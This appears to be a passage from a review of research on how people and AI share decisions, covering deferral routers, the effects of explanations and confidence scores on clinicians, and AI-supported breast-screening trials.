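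Those estimates were the main influence on whether people delegated. Biswas and colleagues report in their abstract that self-confidence reduced delegation even among people with the same opinion of the AI, but in their introduction they report that it had no such effect. Either way, people could trust an assistant too much as a travel planner because it is excellent at grammar, and a single record of its overall accuracy would make the problem worse.

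People who are comfortable delegating to AI don't necessarily do it well. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), people who were more comfortable delegating to AI at the start of a work session were much more confident in what they had produced by the end (a correlation of 0.68), but graders found their work no more valid or complete than other people's. The sample was small, about 20 people judging by the published statistics.

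Language models can also delegate without special training. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a model and a person at different starting points in the same maze and asked them to get either one to the target in as few turns as possible. At each turn, the model could move itself, ask the person to move in a suggested direction, or let the person choose. The researchers varied whose route was shorter.

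Three of the four models could solve these mazes almost perfectly alone. When their own route was shorter or the two routes were equal, they nearly always made the first move themselves. When the person's route was shorter, they began by asking the person to move in 77.5% to 82.5% of games. The fourth model, Command R, solved only 22% of mazes alone and asked the person to move at about the same rate regardless of whose route was shorter. A high rate of human involvement can therefore mean either that a model is making good use of its partner or that it can't do the task alone.

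Li and colleagues recorded 480 games in which the human players were four of the paper's authors, who knew what the experiment was about. The models could also calculate who had the advantage by counting steps on a map. A model has no comparable way to calculate which of two radiologists is better at reading dense breast tissue, so the result doesn't show that language models can judge human skill.

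### What routing does to trust

Routing can raise accuracy without improving people's judgement about when to rely on the AI. The participants who helped reach 87% accuracy in Fügener and colleagues' experiment did not know about the AI, so they can't have learned when to trust it. If a hospital that routed cases this way later switched the router off and showed its radiologists the AI's advice instead, they would be no better prepared to question it.

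Routing may even distort people's view of the AI, because those who work only on deferred cases see it at its worst. Anyone who judged the camera-trap AI by its deferred pictures would think it little better than chance, although it was right on nearly 98% of the others. Their work would also be much harder. Volunteers classified ordinary pictures with about 96% accuracy, compared with 58% for participants who saw deferred pictures without any message. Fügener and colleagues hope that people will find such work more interesting than routine cases, and some may, but constantly judging pictures on which they do only slightly better than chance could also wear them down.

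The person still has to trust the router, especially its estimate of when she is likely to be right. If that estimate is out of date, she may receive the wrong cases and have no way to tell.

### When human skill changes during the day

Most deferral systems assume that a person is as reliable at the end of a shift as at the start. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy mammograms they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also examined records from people who had labelled simple pictures for a research dataset, and found nine who had passed the attention checks but became at least ten points less accurate in the second half of their session.

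Changes like these can turn a good routing rule into a harmful one. In the earlier example, a radiologist who is right on 75% of all scans receives the 40 on which the AI is only 57.5% accurate, and together they get 87 of 100 scans right. If tiredness lowers her accuracy to 55%, the same rule gives 79 correct scans (57 from the AI and 22 from her), one fewer than the AI would get alone. The router therefore needs an estimate of q(x, t), her chance of being right on case x at time t.

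Mou and colleagues estimate q(x, t) from the person's recent results. Their router includes a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of a sequence, and takes as input whether the person's latest checked answer was right. It can then send the person fewer cases if they start making mistakes and more if they improve.

The router learns how a person is performing only from cases she has decided and somebody has checked. If it stops sending her cases because she seems tired, it gets no new evidence that she has recovered and has to rely on the last result it received and on patterns it learned in training. Mou and colleagues test their method with late, wrong and missing feedback, but a hospital would probably face all of these problems at once.

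Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, predict tiredness from workload instead. They assume that a person improves while warming up and then declines. If n is the number of cases she has handled, her accuracy follows two formulas:

Up to n₁ cases: accuracy = s + (p − s) × (n / n₁)²

After that: accuracy = f + (p − f) / (1 + exp[k × (n − n₂)])

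Here s is the expert's accuracy at the start, p is her peak accuracy, which she reaches after n₁ cases, and f is the floor towards which she declines. The number k sets how steep the decline is, and n₂ is the number of cases after which she has fallen halfway from peak to floor. One simulated expert starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and declines towards 50%, so after n₂ cases she is right about 72.5% of the time.

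On this model, each case deferred to the person makes her slightly more tired for the next one. The best router may therefore give the AI a case on which she would do a little better, so that she is less tired for a later one on which she would do much better. Zhang and colleagues train their router to plan ahead in this way, while keeping the number of cases it gives her within set limits.

Both papers report more accurate decisions than existing deferral methods achieve, but both tested their routers on simulated experts. Mou and colleagues based some of theirs on the records of real picture labellers. Zhang and colleagues' experts are less realistic, because at a given level of tiredness their accuracy is the same on every case, whereas real experts are better at some cases than others. Using simulated experts also meant that neither study tested how people would react to the routers.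 A radiologist might resent software that took scans away from her because it classed her as tired, much as operators in Johnson's review sometimes resented automation that took over when their performance dropped.

### Task allocation compared with explanations

None of these experiments directly compares task allocation with explanations by giving one group explained advice on every case and another group only the cases an AI has deferred. The quiz tournament included both delegation and explained advice, but on different kinds of question, so it can't show which worked better. Gor and colleagues argue that researchers rarely examine the two together, citing a review of 66 studies. Cohen and colleagues compared explanations with selective automation on visual puzzles, but only by calculation.

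Gains from separate experiments are hard to compare because the benefit of routing cases between people and AI depends so much on the task. In Fügener and colleagues' experiment, letting the AI delegate photographs to people added ten percentage points to its accuracy, as people were often right where the AI was wrong. A similar rule added less than half a percentage point on the questions used by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, because people could seldom correct the model's answers.

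## Experiments with doctors and other clinicians

Most participants in the experiments so far were volunteers who judged incomes, photographs or puzzles for small payments. Doctors know much more about the cases they judge, so they may be better at spotting a poor explanation or doubting a high score, but they could be just as easy to persuade. Researchers have tested this mainly with written cases and medical images.

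### Heatmaps from a biased AI

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to estimate the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in patients with acute respiratory failure. They based their estimates on each patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They judged two patients without AI and then six with an AI's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps on the X-rays.

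| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard AI with heatmaps | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased AI with heatmaps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heatmaps contained clear signs of the bias. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density, that reveal a patient's age. The patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it. Fok and Weld had used a highlight outside the lung as an example of an explanation that gives a doctor good reason to distrust an AI. In this experiment, heatmaps of that kind improved accuracy with the biased AI by only 2.3 points, which could easily be due to chance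 (confidence interval −2.7 to +7.2). A useful benefit is still possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

The explanations may have had little effect partly because clinicians weren't looking for bias. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of them didn't know an AI model could be systematically biased. A heatmap also shows where a model's evidence is but not what that evidence is, so clinicians had to work out that highlighted bones meant the model was estimating age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these explanations obvious and was surprised that they had so little effect.

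A confidence score might not have helped either. The biased model's high ratings for pneumonia already looked confident, and they were wrong for a reason the model could not detect. Its measured accuracy on patients over 80 would have exposed the problem much more directly. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test the effect of providing that figure, and a hospital could provide it only if someone had checked the model's results by age.

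### Explanations and probabilities compared directly

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested explanations and probabilities separately and together. They asked 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years to answer 15 exam questions about which of five drugs to prescribe. The students spread 100 percentage points across the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and could then change their answers. The model was right on 73.4% of the questions, and the students had averaged 61.7% on similar questions on their own.

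Some students saw a single recommendation, while others saw the model's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. Half of each group also read the model's reasoning. The table shows the average percentage that students assigned to the right drug in their final answers.

| Advice | Model right | Model wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
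| Probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| Recommendation and explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Probabilities and explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

This comparison between explanations alone and confidence scores alone is much better than the earlier ones because it had about 64 students in each group. Students who saw explanations had the higher average, 72.1% against 67.7%. But when the model was wrong, students who saw only confidence scores placed more than twice as much on the right drug as students who saw only an explained recommendation. Judging by the published standard errors, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A hospital that wanted the best average would therefore choose explanations, but confidence scores would be the better choice if it relied on its doctors to catch the model's errors.

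As in the visual puzzles that Cohen and colleagues used, the probabilities may have helped partly because they revealed the model's second choice.

Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing probabilities makes explanations more harmful. When the model was wrong, adding an explanation lowered performance by 6.6 points for students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points for those who saw a single recommendation. The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The 3.5-point difference is barely larger than its standard error of about 3.2, and the students who saw probabilities did better without an explanation, so their performance had more room to drop. Even with an explanation, they did better on the model's errors than students who saw a single recommendation with an explanation.

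Explanations were most harmful when students had started out right and the model then gave them wrong advice. These students kept an average of 35.7% on the right drug without an explanation and 21.3% with one. Explanations helped students who started out wrong and received right advice. They moved to 74.6% on the right drug without an explanation and 88.4% with one.

The researchers also calculated how accurate a student seemed to think the model was. If p is the probability a student gives the recommended drug before the advice and π the probability afterwards, the implied accuracy μ satisfies:

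μ / (1 − μ) = [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − p) / 4p]

The 4 accounts for the four other drugs the model could have chosen. A student who moves from 30% to 85%, for instance, is treating the model as about 77% accurate. Explanations raised the average implied accuracy from 83.9% to 88.2% when the model was right and from 75.8% to 79.2% when it was wrong. Students therefore trusted the model more whether it was right or wrong, and became hardly any better at telling which it was.

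Across both formats, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the model was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the model was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, explanations would raise average accuracy with any model that is right more than about 44% of the time. A trial that reports only average accuracy could therefore miss the harm explanations do when the model is wrong.

### Trust in melanoma diagnoses

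In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) studied 116 clinicians who judged whether magnified photographs of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The clinicians worked first without AI, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with an explanation and a confidence score added. The explanation listed features that dermatologists themselves look for, such as grey patterns, and outlined them on the photograph.

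| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis, explanation and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

(Accuracy here is the average of the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on moles.)

The AI's diagnosis made clinicians significantly more accurate, but the explanation and confidence score added less than a point of accuracy (p = .34). With these additions, clinicians agreed with the AI significantly more often. Their agreement with its wrong answers also rose by almost five points, though this could be due to chance.

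Judging by the paper's published averages, trust rose with explanations from about 6.7 to just under 7.0 on the ten-point scale, or roughly 3.5%. The paper's main result is a rise of 17.5%, which makes the change sound larger than it was. That figure is probably an average of the percentage changes for individual images, which gives more weight to increases than to decreases. If one rating goes from 2 to 4 and another from 4 to 2, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average to +25% even though the average rating is unchanged.

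Trust also didn't follow the AI's confidence. Clinicians' trust ratings averaged 6.95 when the AI was confident and 6.96 when it was uncertain, even though the researchers had corrected its confidence scores to make them well calibrated. Trust was much more closely related to whether clinicians agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they didn't. Clinicians were slightly more confident in their own diagnoses when the AI was confident, so they hadn't ignored its confidence scores entirely.

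These are ratings of trust, so they can't show whether clinicians overruled uncertain diagnoses more often. The explanation and the confidence score also appeared together, always in the last phase, so either of them, or growing familiarity with the system, could have raised trust. Trust ratings may also be a poor guide to what helps clinicians, since *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* (Ríos-Díaz, 2026) found that explainability affected the ratings far more than stated accuracy did.

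The later *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) was more favourable to explanations. Its 76 dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with an explained AI than with a standard one, a significant difference. Explanations in dermatologists' own terms may well be easier to check than an ordinary heatmap. In the 2024 study, clinicians with more experience examining magnified skin images tended to gain slightly more from the explanations, which fits this idea. But average accuracy could also rise because clinicians follow a good AI more often, as happened with Khanna's students.

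Explanations may also help clinicians tell right answers from wrong ones. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) tested an AI that identifies genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. After a wrong prediction, clinicians' confidence fell by 0.154 with an explanation and 0.056 without one. After a right prediction, it rose by 0.409 with an explanation and 0.296 without one. Calibrated trust requires this pattern, but the standard errors were large, and the study would need more participants to confirm it.

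### How radiologists combine their judgement with the AI's

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 working paper, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz gave professional radiologists X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the probabilities didn't reliably do so, even though they contained useful information.

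The researchers attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's probabilities too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent even though both were based largely on the same image.

Suppose half of all patients sent for a certain X-ray have pneumonia. A radiologist puts the chance for one patient at 70%, while the AI puts it at 10% because of a detail she missed. If their evidence is independent, the correct combined estimate is about 21%. If she gives the AI's evidence only half its proper weight, she arrives at 44% and may treat a patient who probably doesn't need it.

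For another patient, the doctor and the AI both estimate 70% because of the same shadow. The AI's answer adds no new evidence, so her estimate should stay at 70%. If she treats that answer as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate to 84%, or to 78% if she gives it half weight. Underweighting the AI therefore doesn't make up for counting evidence twice. She still becomes too confident when both estimates rest on the same evidence, and she adjusts too little when the AI has evidence she lacks.

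Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, the best system would give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help. Radiologists would then rarely have to combine their own probability estimates with the AI's. The drawback is that some cases need both the radiologist's knowledge of the patient and the AI's reading of the image, and this arrangement would usually use only one of them.

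*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) supports dividing the work. It compared doctors with an AI at recognising acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, on chest X-rays. The AI was often more accurate when the doctors were unsure, and the doctors were more accurate when the AI was unsure. Having the AI read each X-ray first and defer to a doctor when unsure gave better results than either alone. Dividing the work like this works well when doctors and AI complement each other in this way, which they did not in the experiment by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues.

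### Asking doctors to question the AI

If doctors combine advice badly, it might help to make them consider whether the AI is right. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this with 20 doctors in Japan. Each doctor read 20 real patients' medical histories, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and had three minutes per case to suggest up to three. The AI's list included the right diagnosis in half the cases. Ten of the doctors also had to say whether they thought it did.

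The doctors who answered this question were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others, but the difference wasn't significant. The study found no evidence that the question helped, but it was only large enough to detect a change of about 15 percentage points, so it can't rule out a smaller benefit or harm.

The answers show why asking doctors whether the list contained the right diagnosis may not have worked. They correctly said it was there in 87 of 100 judgements when it was on the list, but noticed it was missing in only 36 of 100 when it wasn't. They mostly assumed that a list of ten must contain the right diagnosis, and the question gave them no new way to check.

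Sakamoto and colleagues also report that doctors got the diagnosis right 54.5% of the time when they judged the list correctly and 20.8% of the time when they misjudged it. A doctor who has already recognised appendicitis can easily see whether it is on the list, so the same knowledge produces both the right diagnosis and the right judgement. The difference therefore doesn't show that judging the list well improves diagnosis. To test whether better calibration improves diagnosis, researchers would have to give doctors evidence about the list's reliability, such as how often it contains the right diagnosis for patients with similar symptoms.

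### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors learn to distrust a bad system by seeing what happens to their patients. They ran two experiments with a total of 223 people, recruited online, who said they worked as doctors. Each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

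| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Treated, if labelled highly sensitive | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, if labelled barely sensitive | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, highly sensitive | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, barely sensitive | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' own choices made the labels look right. Because the doctors gave the drug to more of the supposedly sensitive patients, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. A doctor could discover that the labels were wrong only by comparing the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other, or the untreated with the untreated.

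That excuse doesn't apply to the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered regardless of their label or whether they were treated. Each doctor left about 25 patients untreated on average, and could have noticed that they recovered just as often. Doctors still rated the drug as moderately effective, and as more effective for patients the AI had called sensitive. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in people without medical training, so professional experience seems to have done little to prevent the error on this task.

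The researchers accept that some deference was reasonable. The disease was unfamiliar, the doctors had no other information about the patients, and medical training encourages people to follow established classifications. Neither experiment included a group without labels or a group with labels from a human specialist, so the results can't show that doctors deferred because the labels came from an AI. But deference doesn't explain why the doctors in the second experiment thought a useless drug worked.

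These results also show a limit of using feedback to calibrate trust. Li and Steyvers's participants learned to correct misleading confidence scores, but they found out after every round whether the AI had been right. A patient's recovery doesn't reveal whether a label was right, because some patients recover anyway. Doctors had to remember dozens of outcomes and compare the right groups. Software could have done this for them and shown that the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, for both groups. Such a track record might have helped doctors calibrate their trust when individual outcomes didn't, but the experiments didn't include one.

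### What written cases can't show

Doctors in these experiments know that nobody will be harmed if they are wrong. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) notes that this may have changed how much its participants relied on advice. A doctor responsible for a real patient might check more carefully, or might follow the AI because overruling it would be harder to defend.

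Researchers also have to include many AI errors to study them. The AI's list lacked the right diagnosis in half of Sakamoto's cases, and half of the AI predictions shown to Jabbour's clinicians came from a biased model. If a hospital's AI is wrong on one case in 50, doctors may become less watchful than they are during an hour-long experiment with unusually difficult cases. They may also learn over several months where the AI tends to fail, which an experiment with nine or 20 cases gives them little chance to do.

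A written case also contains a fixed set of facts, whereas in practice a doctor who doubts an AI can question the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* might therefore overstate the harm from a biased model, if clinicians would have corrected some of their mistakes later. It could also understate the harm, if an early wrong diagnosis discouraged them from ordering the test that would have revealed the mistake.

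Simulations can recreate some of the conditions of clinical work. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), doctors assessed six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis. They examined a mannequin and reviewed its data before an experimenter playing the nurse asked what to prescribe for the next hour. This setup is closer to a hospital ward than an online questionnaire is, but the doctors knew the patient was a mannequin. Only trials with real patients, such as those in breast screening, can show whether sharing work with an AI in a particular way helps find more disease.

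## Task allocation in real caseloads

The easiest way to test task allocation on real patients is to replay past cases. Researchers take old scans, the doctors' original decisions and the patients' later diagnoses, and calculate how many cancers a routing rule would have found. A replay can show whether doctors and an AI make different errors, but not how doctors would behave under the rule. Observing a system in daily use shows how they behave, though the cases they handle with AI may differ from the rest. A randomised trial removes that problem by deciding at random which cases are handled with AI. It can show that a new arrangement works better than the old one, but not which part is responsible.

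Most of the evidence on task allocation in real caseloads comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram and recall women with suspicious ones for further tests. Screening finds cancer in only about six of every 1,000 women, so radiologists spend most of their time on images of healthy breasts.

### Replaying old mammograms

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested a rule with two thresholds. An AI gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 1. It classifies images below the lower threshold as normal and images above the upper one as suspicious, and a radiologist decides the rest without knowing the score. The researchers set the lower threshold so that 97% of cancers in a separate set of images scored above it, and the upper one so that 98% of healthy women scored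 below it.

They then tested the rule retrospectively on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two German sites whose data was not used to train the AI. The AI alone found fewer cancers than the average radiologist and raised more false alarms. Under the rule, the AI and the radiologist together did better than either alone on both counts. This is possible because an AI that is worse than a radiologist overall can still be better on the images it is sure about. The AI correctly settled 63% of the images as normal.

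*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that learns where to draw the boundaries between cases for the AI and cases for clinicians. It uses the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each past case to estimate, for every score, whether the AI or the clinicians would give better results. It needs no access to the image or the AI's workings, so a hospital could add it to an AI made by another company.

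What counts as better depends on a number λ between 0 and 1, which sets the balance between sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and specificity (the share of healthy women cleared):

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

Suppose the past cases include 100 women with cancer and 10,000 without. In one range of scores, the AI cleared everybody, while clinicians recalled four women with cancer and 200 without. Deferring these cases to clinicians would raise sensitivity by four percentage points and lower specificity by two. Doing so is worthwhile if λ is 0.5, but not if it is 0.25.

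The researchers fitted CoDoC to 12,169 British cases, of which only 243 were cancers. With so few cancers, estimates for any single score are unreliable and many different boundaries can fit the data equally well, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. The researchers tested it on records of 25,856 other women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months.

| Replay | Sensitivity | Specificity |
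|---|---|---|
| German data: one radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| German data: AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| German data: two-threshold rule | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| British data: double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| British data: AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| British data: CoDoC set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| British data: CoDoC set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The British result is more impressive because CoDoC improved on double reading and cut clinicians' workload by about two-thirds. The paper reports a 25% drop in false positives, though the drop calculated from the specificities in its table is about 21%. Leibig and colleagues compared their rule with only one radiologist. They also left out every cancer that screening had missed, so their replay couldn't count a cancer that both the radiologists and the AI had wrongly cleared.

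CoDoC's routing doesn't help with every commercial AI. In screening chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three AIs. With two others, the researchers showed that no rule based on the AI's score could have produced a significant improvement.

Neither replay could show how radiologists would behave under routing, because their recorded decisions were made when they read every image without AI. Under routing, they would see mostly uncertain cases and know why they had been sent them. In experiments with animal pictures and simulated patients, knowing about a deferral could change people's answers for better or worse. Leibig and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the radiologist would accept every normal report and every warning from the AI. Google DeepMind (2023), which helped to develop CoDoC, described its settings as "hypothetical".

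An AI's scores can also change when it moves from old images to new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes tests of Google's mammography AI in the British health service. The researchers ran the AI on 115,973 past mammograms, then on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care. The new scores followed a different pattern, so the thresholds needed recalibrating before a system could use them to route cases to the right reader.

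### A randomised trial in Sweden

The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of images at each level. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

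The AI's score therefore determined how many people read an image, but the AI never cleared or recalled a woman by itself. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the image first and then turned on marks showing areas the AI had flagged as suspicious. For the riskiest 1% of images, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

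The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
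| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Cancers that appear between screenings matter most here because they include those that screening missed and tend to be more dangerous. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. That range stays below the limit of 20% more that the researchers had set in advance, so the trial shows that the new arrangement is unlikely to be much worse by this measure, but not that it is better.

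The rise in sensitivity was significant. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the cancers that appeared before the next screening, so it goes up whenever screening finds more cancers, even if just as many appear later. The published rates imply about 82 later cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. If the AI group had also had 93, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Some of the 76 extra cancers found may have been ones that the next screening would have caught, or that would never have caused harm. But the trial found no increase in the least aggressive type of early, non-invasive cancer, which is the main concern in overdiagnosis.

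In the trial by Lång and colleagues, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, but the researchers didn't measure the time saved. The trial mostly removed second readings of low-risk images, which are probably quick to read, so the saving in hours may be less than 44%.

Routing probably explains the reduced workload but not the extra cancers. Over 90% of women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, and removing a reader is unlikely to increase detection. The risk scores, the marks and the instruction to recall the riskiest cases are more plausible reasons for the increase. Two earlier studies, in which AI could send images to radiologists for joint review, found only 4% to 5% more cancers than double reading. Hernström and colleagues cite these studies and suggest that giving radiologists the AI's information while they read may account for MASAI's larger gain, although the studies also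 used different software.

This makes MASAI hard to use as evidence for the 2022 proposal. The trial combined task allocation with something like a confidence score, as the proposal recommends. But it also used marks on images, which resemble the heatmaps that designers would rely on less under the proposal. No group received only routing or only marks, and none received a fuller explanation, so the trial can't show which tool helped most.

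The trial didn't measure trust either, but its designers displayed the scores to bias the radiologists, expecting them to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the riskiest 1%, despite the instruction. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, 136 of the 189 they recalled from this group had cancer. Radiologists often overruled the AI, but we can't tell from these figures how often they were right to do so.

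The AI group found 20% more cancers than the control group in that earlier analysis and 29% more at the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the AI, and perhaps trusted it more after seeing the test results of women they had recalled. The increase could also be chance, since the last quarter of the trial added only about 150 cancers. If feedback did build trust, that feedback was mostly about high scores, because a cancer that radiologists missed after a low score might not be diagnosed for two years.

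### Radiologists who chose when to use the AI

The PRAIM study observed German radiologists using the two-threshold approach in ordinary work. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection*, followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The software came from the company behind Leibig and colleagues' replay. The AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal, but radiologists still read them all. If a radiologist cleared an image that the AI had rated highly suspicious, a warning appeared and showed the suspicious area. This is similar to designs that make people answer before seeing the AI's advice.

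In the group with AI, radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and accepted 1,077, or 48%. The replay had treated every warning as accepted. The accepted warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected warnings were also right.

Radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use the AI software. The researchers hadn't expected that some would use the AI software to read the images tagged as normal, then switch to their usual program for the rest. The usual program had better zoom tools and made it easier to discuss difficult images with colleagues. Because of this switching, the AI group contained more low-risk images than the group without AI.

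Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to cases that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given who read them and how the AI had tagged them. After the correction, radiologists with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.7, while recalling about the same share of women. The uncorrected rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the apparent benefit depends on the correction. The researchers tested the correction in several ways and got similar results, but a randomised trial wouldn't have needed it. About 60% of the extra cancers were non-invasive, so overdiagnosis could account for more of the increase than in MASAI.

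### Call workers who overruled wrong scores

Replays and trials of screening mostly involve an AI that is working as intended, but De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a malfunctioning one in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, software gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave the highest-risk cases uninvestigated.

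The county later discovered that a technical fault had caused some of the software's inputs to be wrong, often zero instead of the correct value. Most of the scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. The researchers recalculated the scores and checked whether workers had followed the incorrect ones.

When the displayed score was 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the calls whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the calls that the software labelled as mandatory and 57% of those it labelled by mistake.

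The workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the software. They had the call and the county's original records, and they may have given these more weight than the score. They had also learned to do the job without a score, so workers who started later might have done worse. The software offered no explanation and didn't display the information it had used. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying it might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from opening the records and finding the correct information.

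If the county had let the software dismiss every low-scoring call, nobody would have looked at the families whose scores were low by mistake. Instead, workers investigated about 30% of calls even at the lowest scores. Routing calls by score couldn't have protected these families, because a low score caused by missing information looks the same as a correct one.

### Who catches confident errors

The case for leaving some images unread is strong on average. In MASAI's first 80,000 women, radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 women in the AI group with scores of 1 to 7. At the 50 images an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, that is about 100 hours of reading for each cancer. Skipping these readings would have removed around two-thirds of the AI group's remaining reading work, but would have missed six of its 244 detected cancers.

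Eisemann and colleagues made a similar calculation for PRAIM. If nobody had read the images tagged as normal, the AI group would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among them. Its cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than that of the group without AI, down from 17.6%, and it would have recalled 15% fewer women. A hospital could spend the time saved on difficult images, much like Agarwal and colleagues' proposal to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI.

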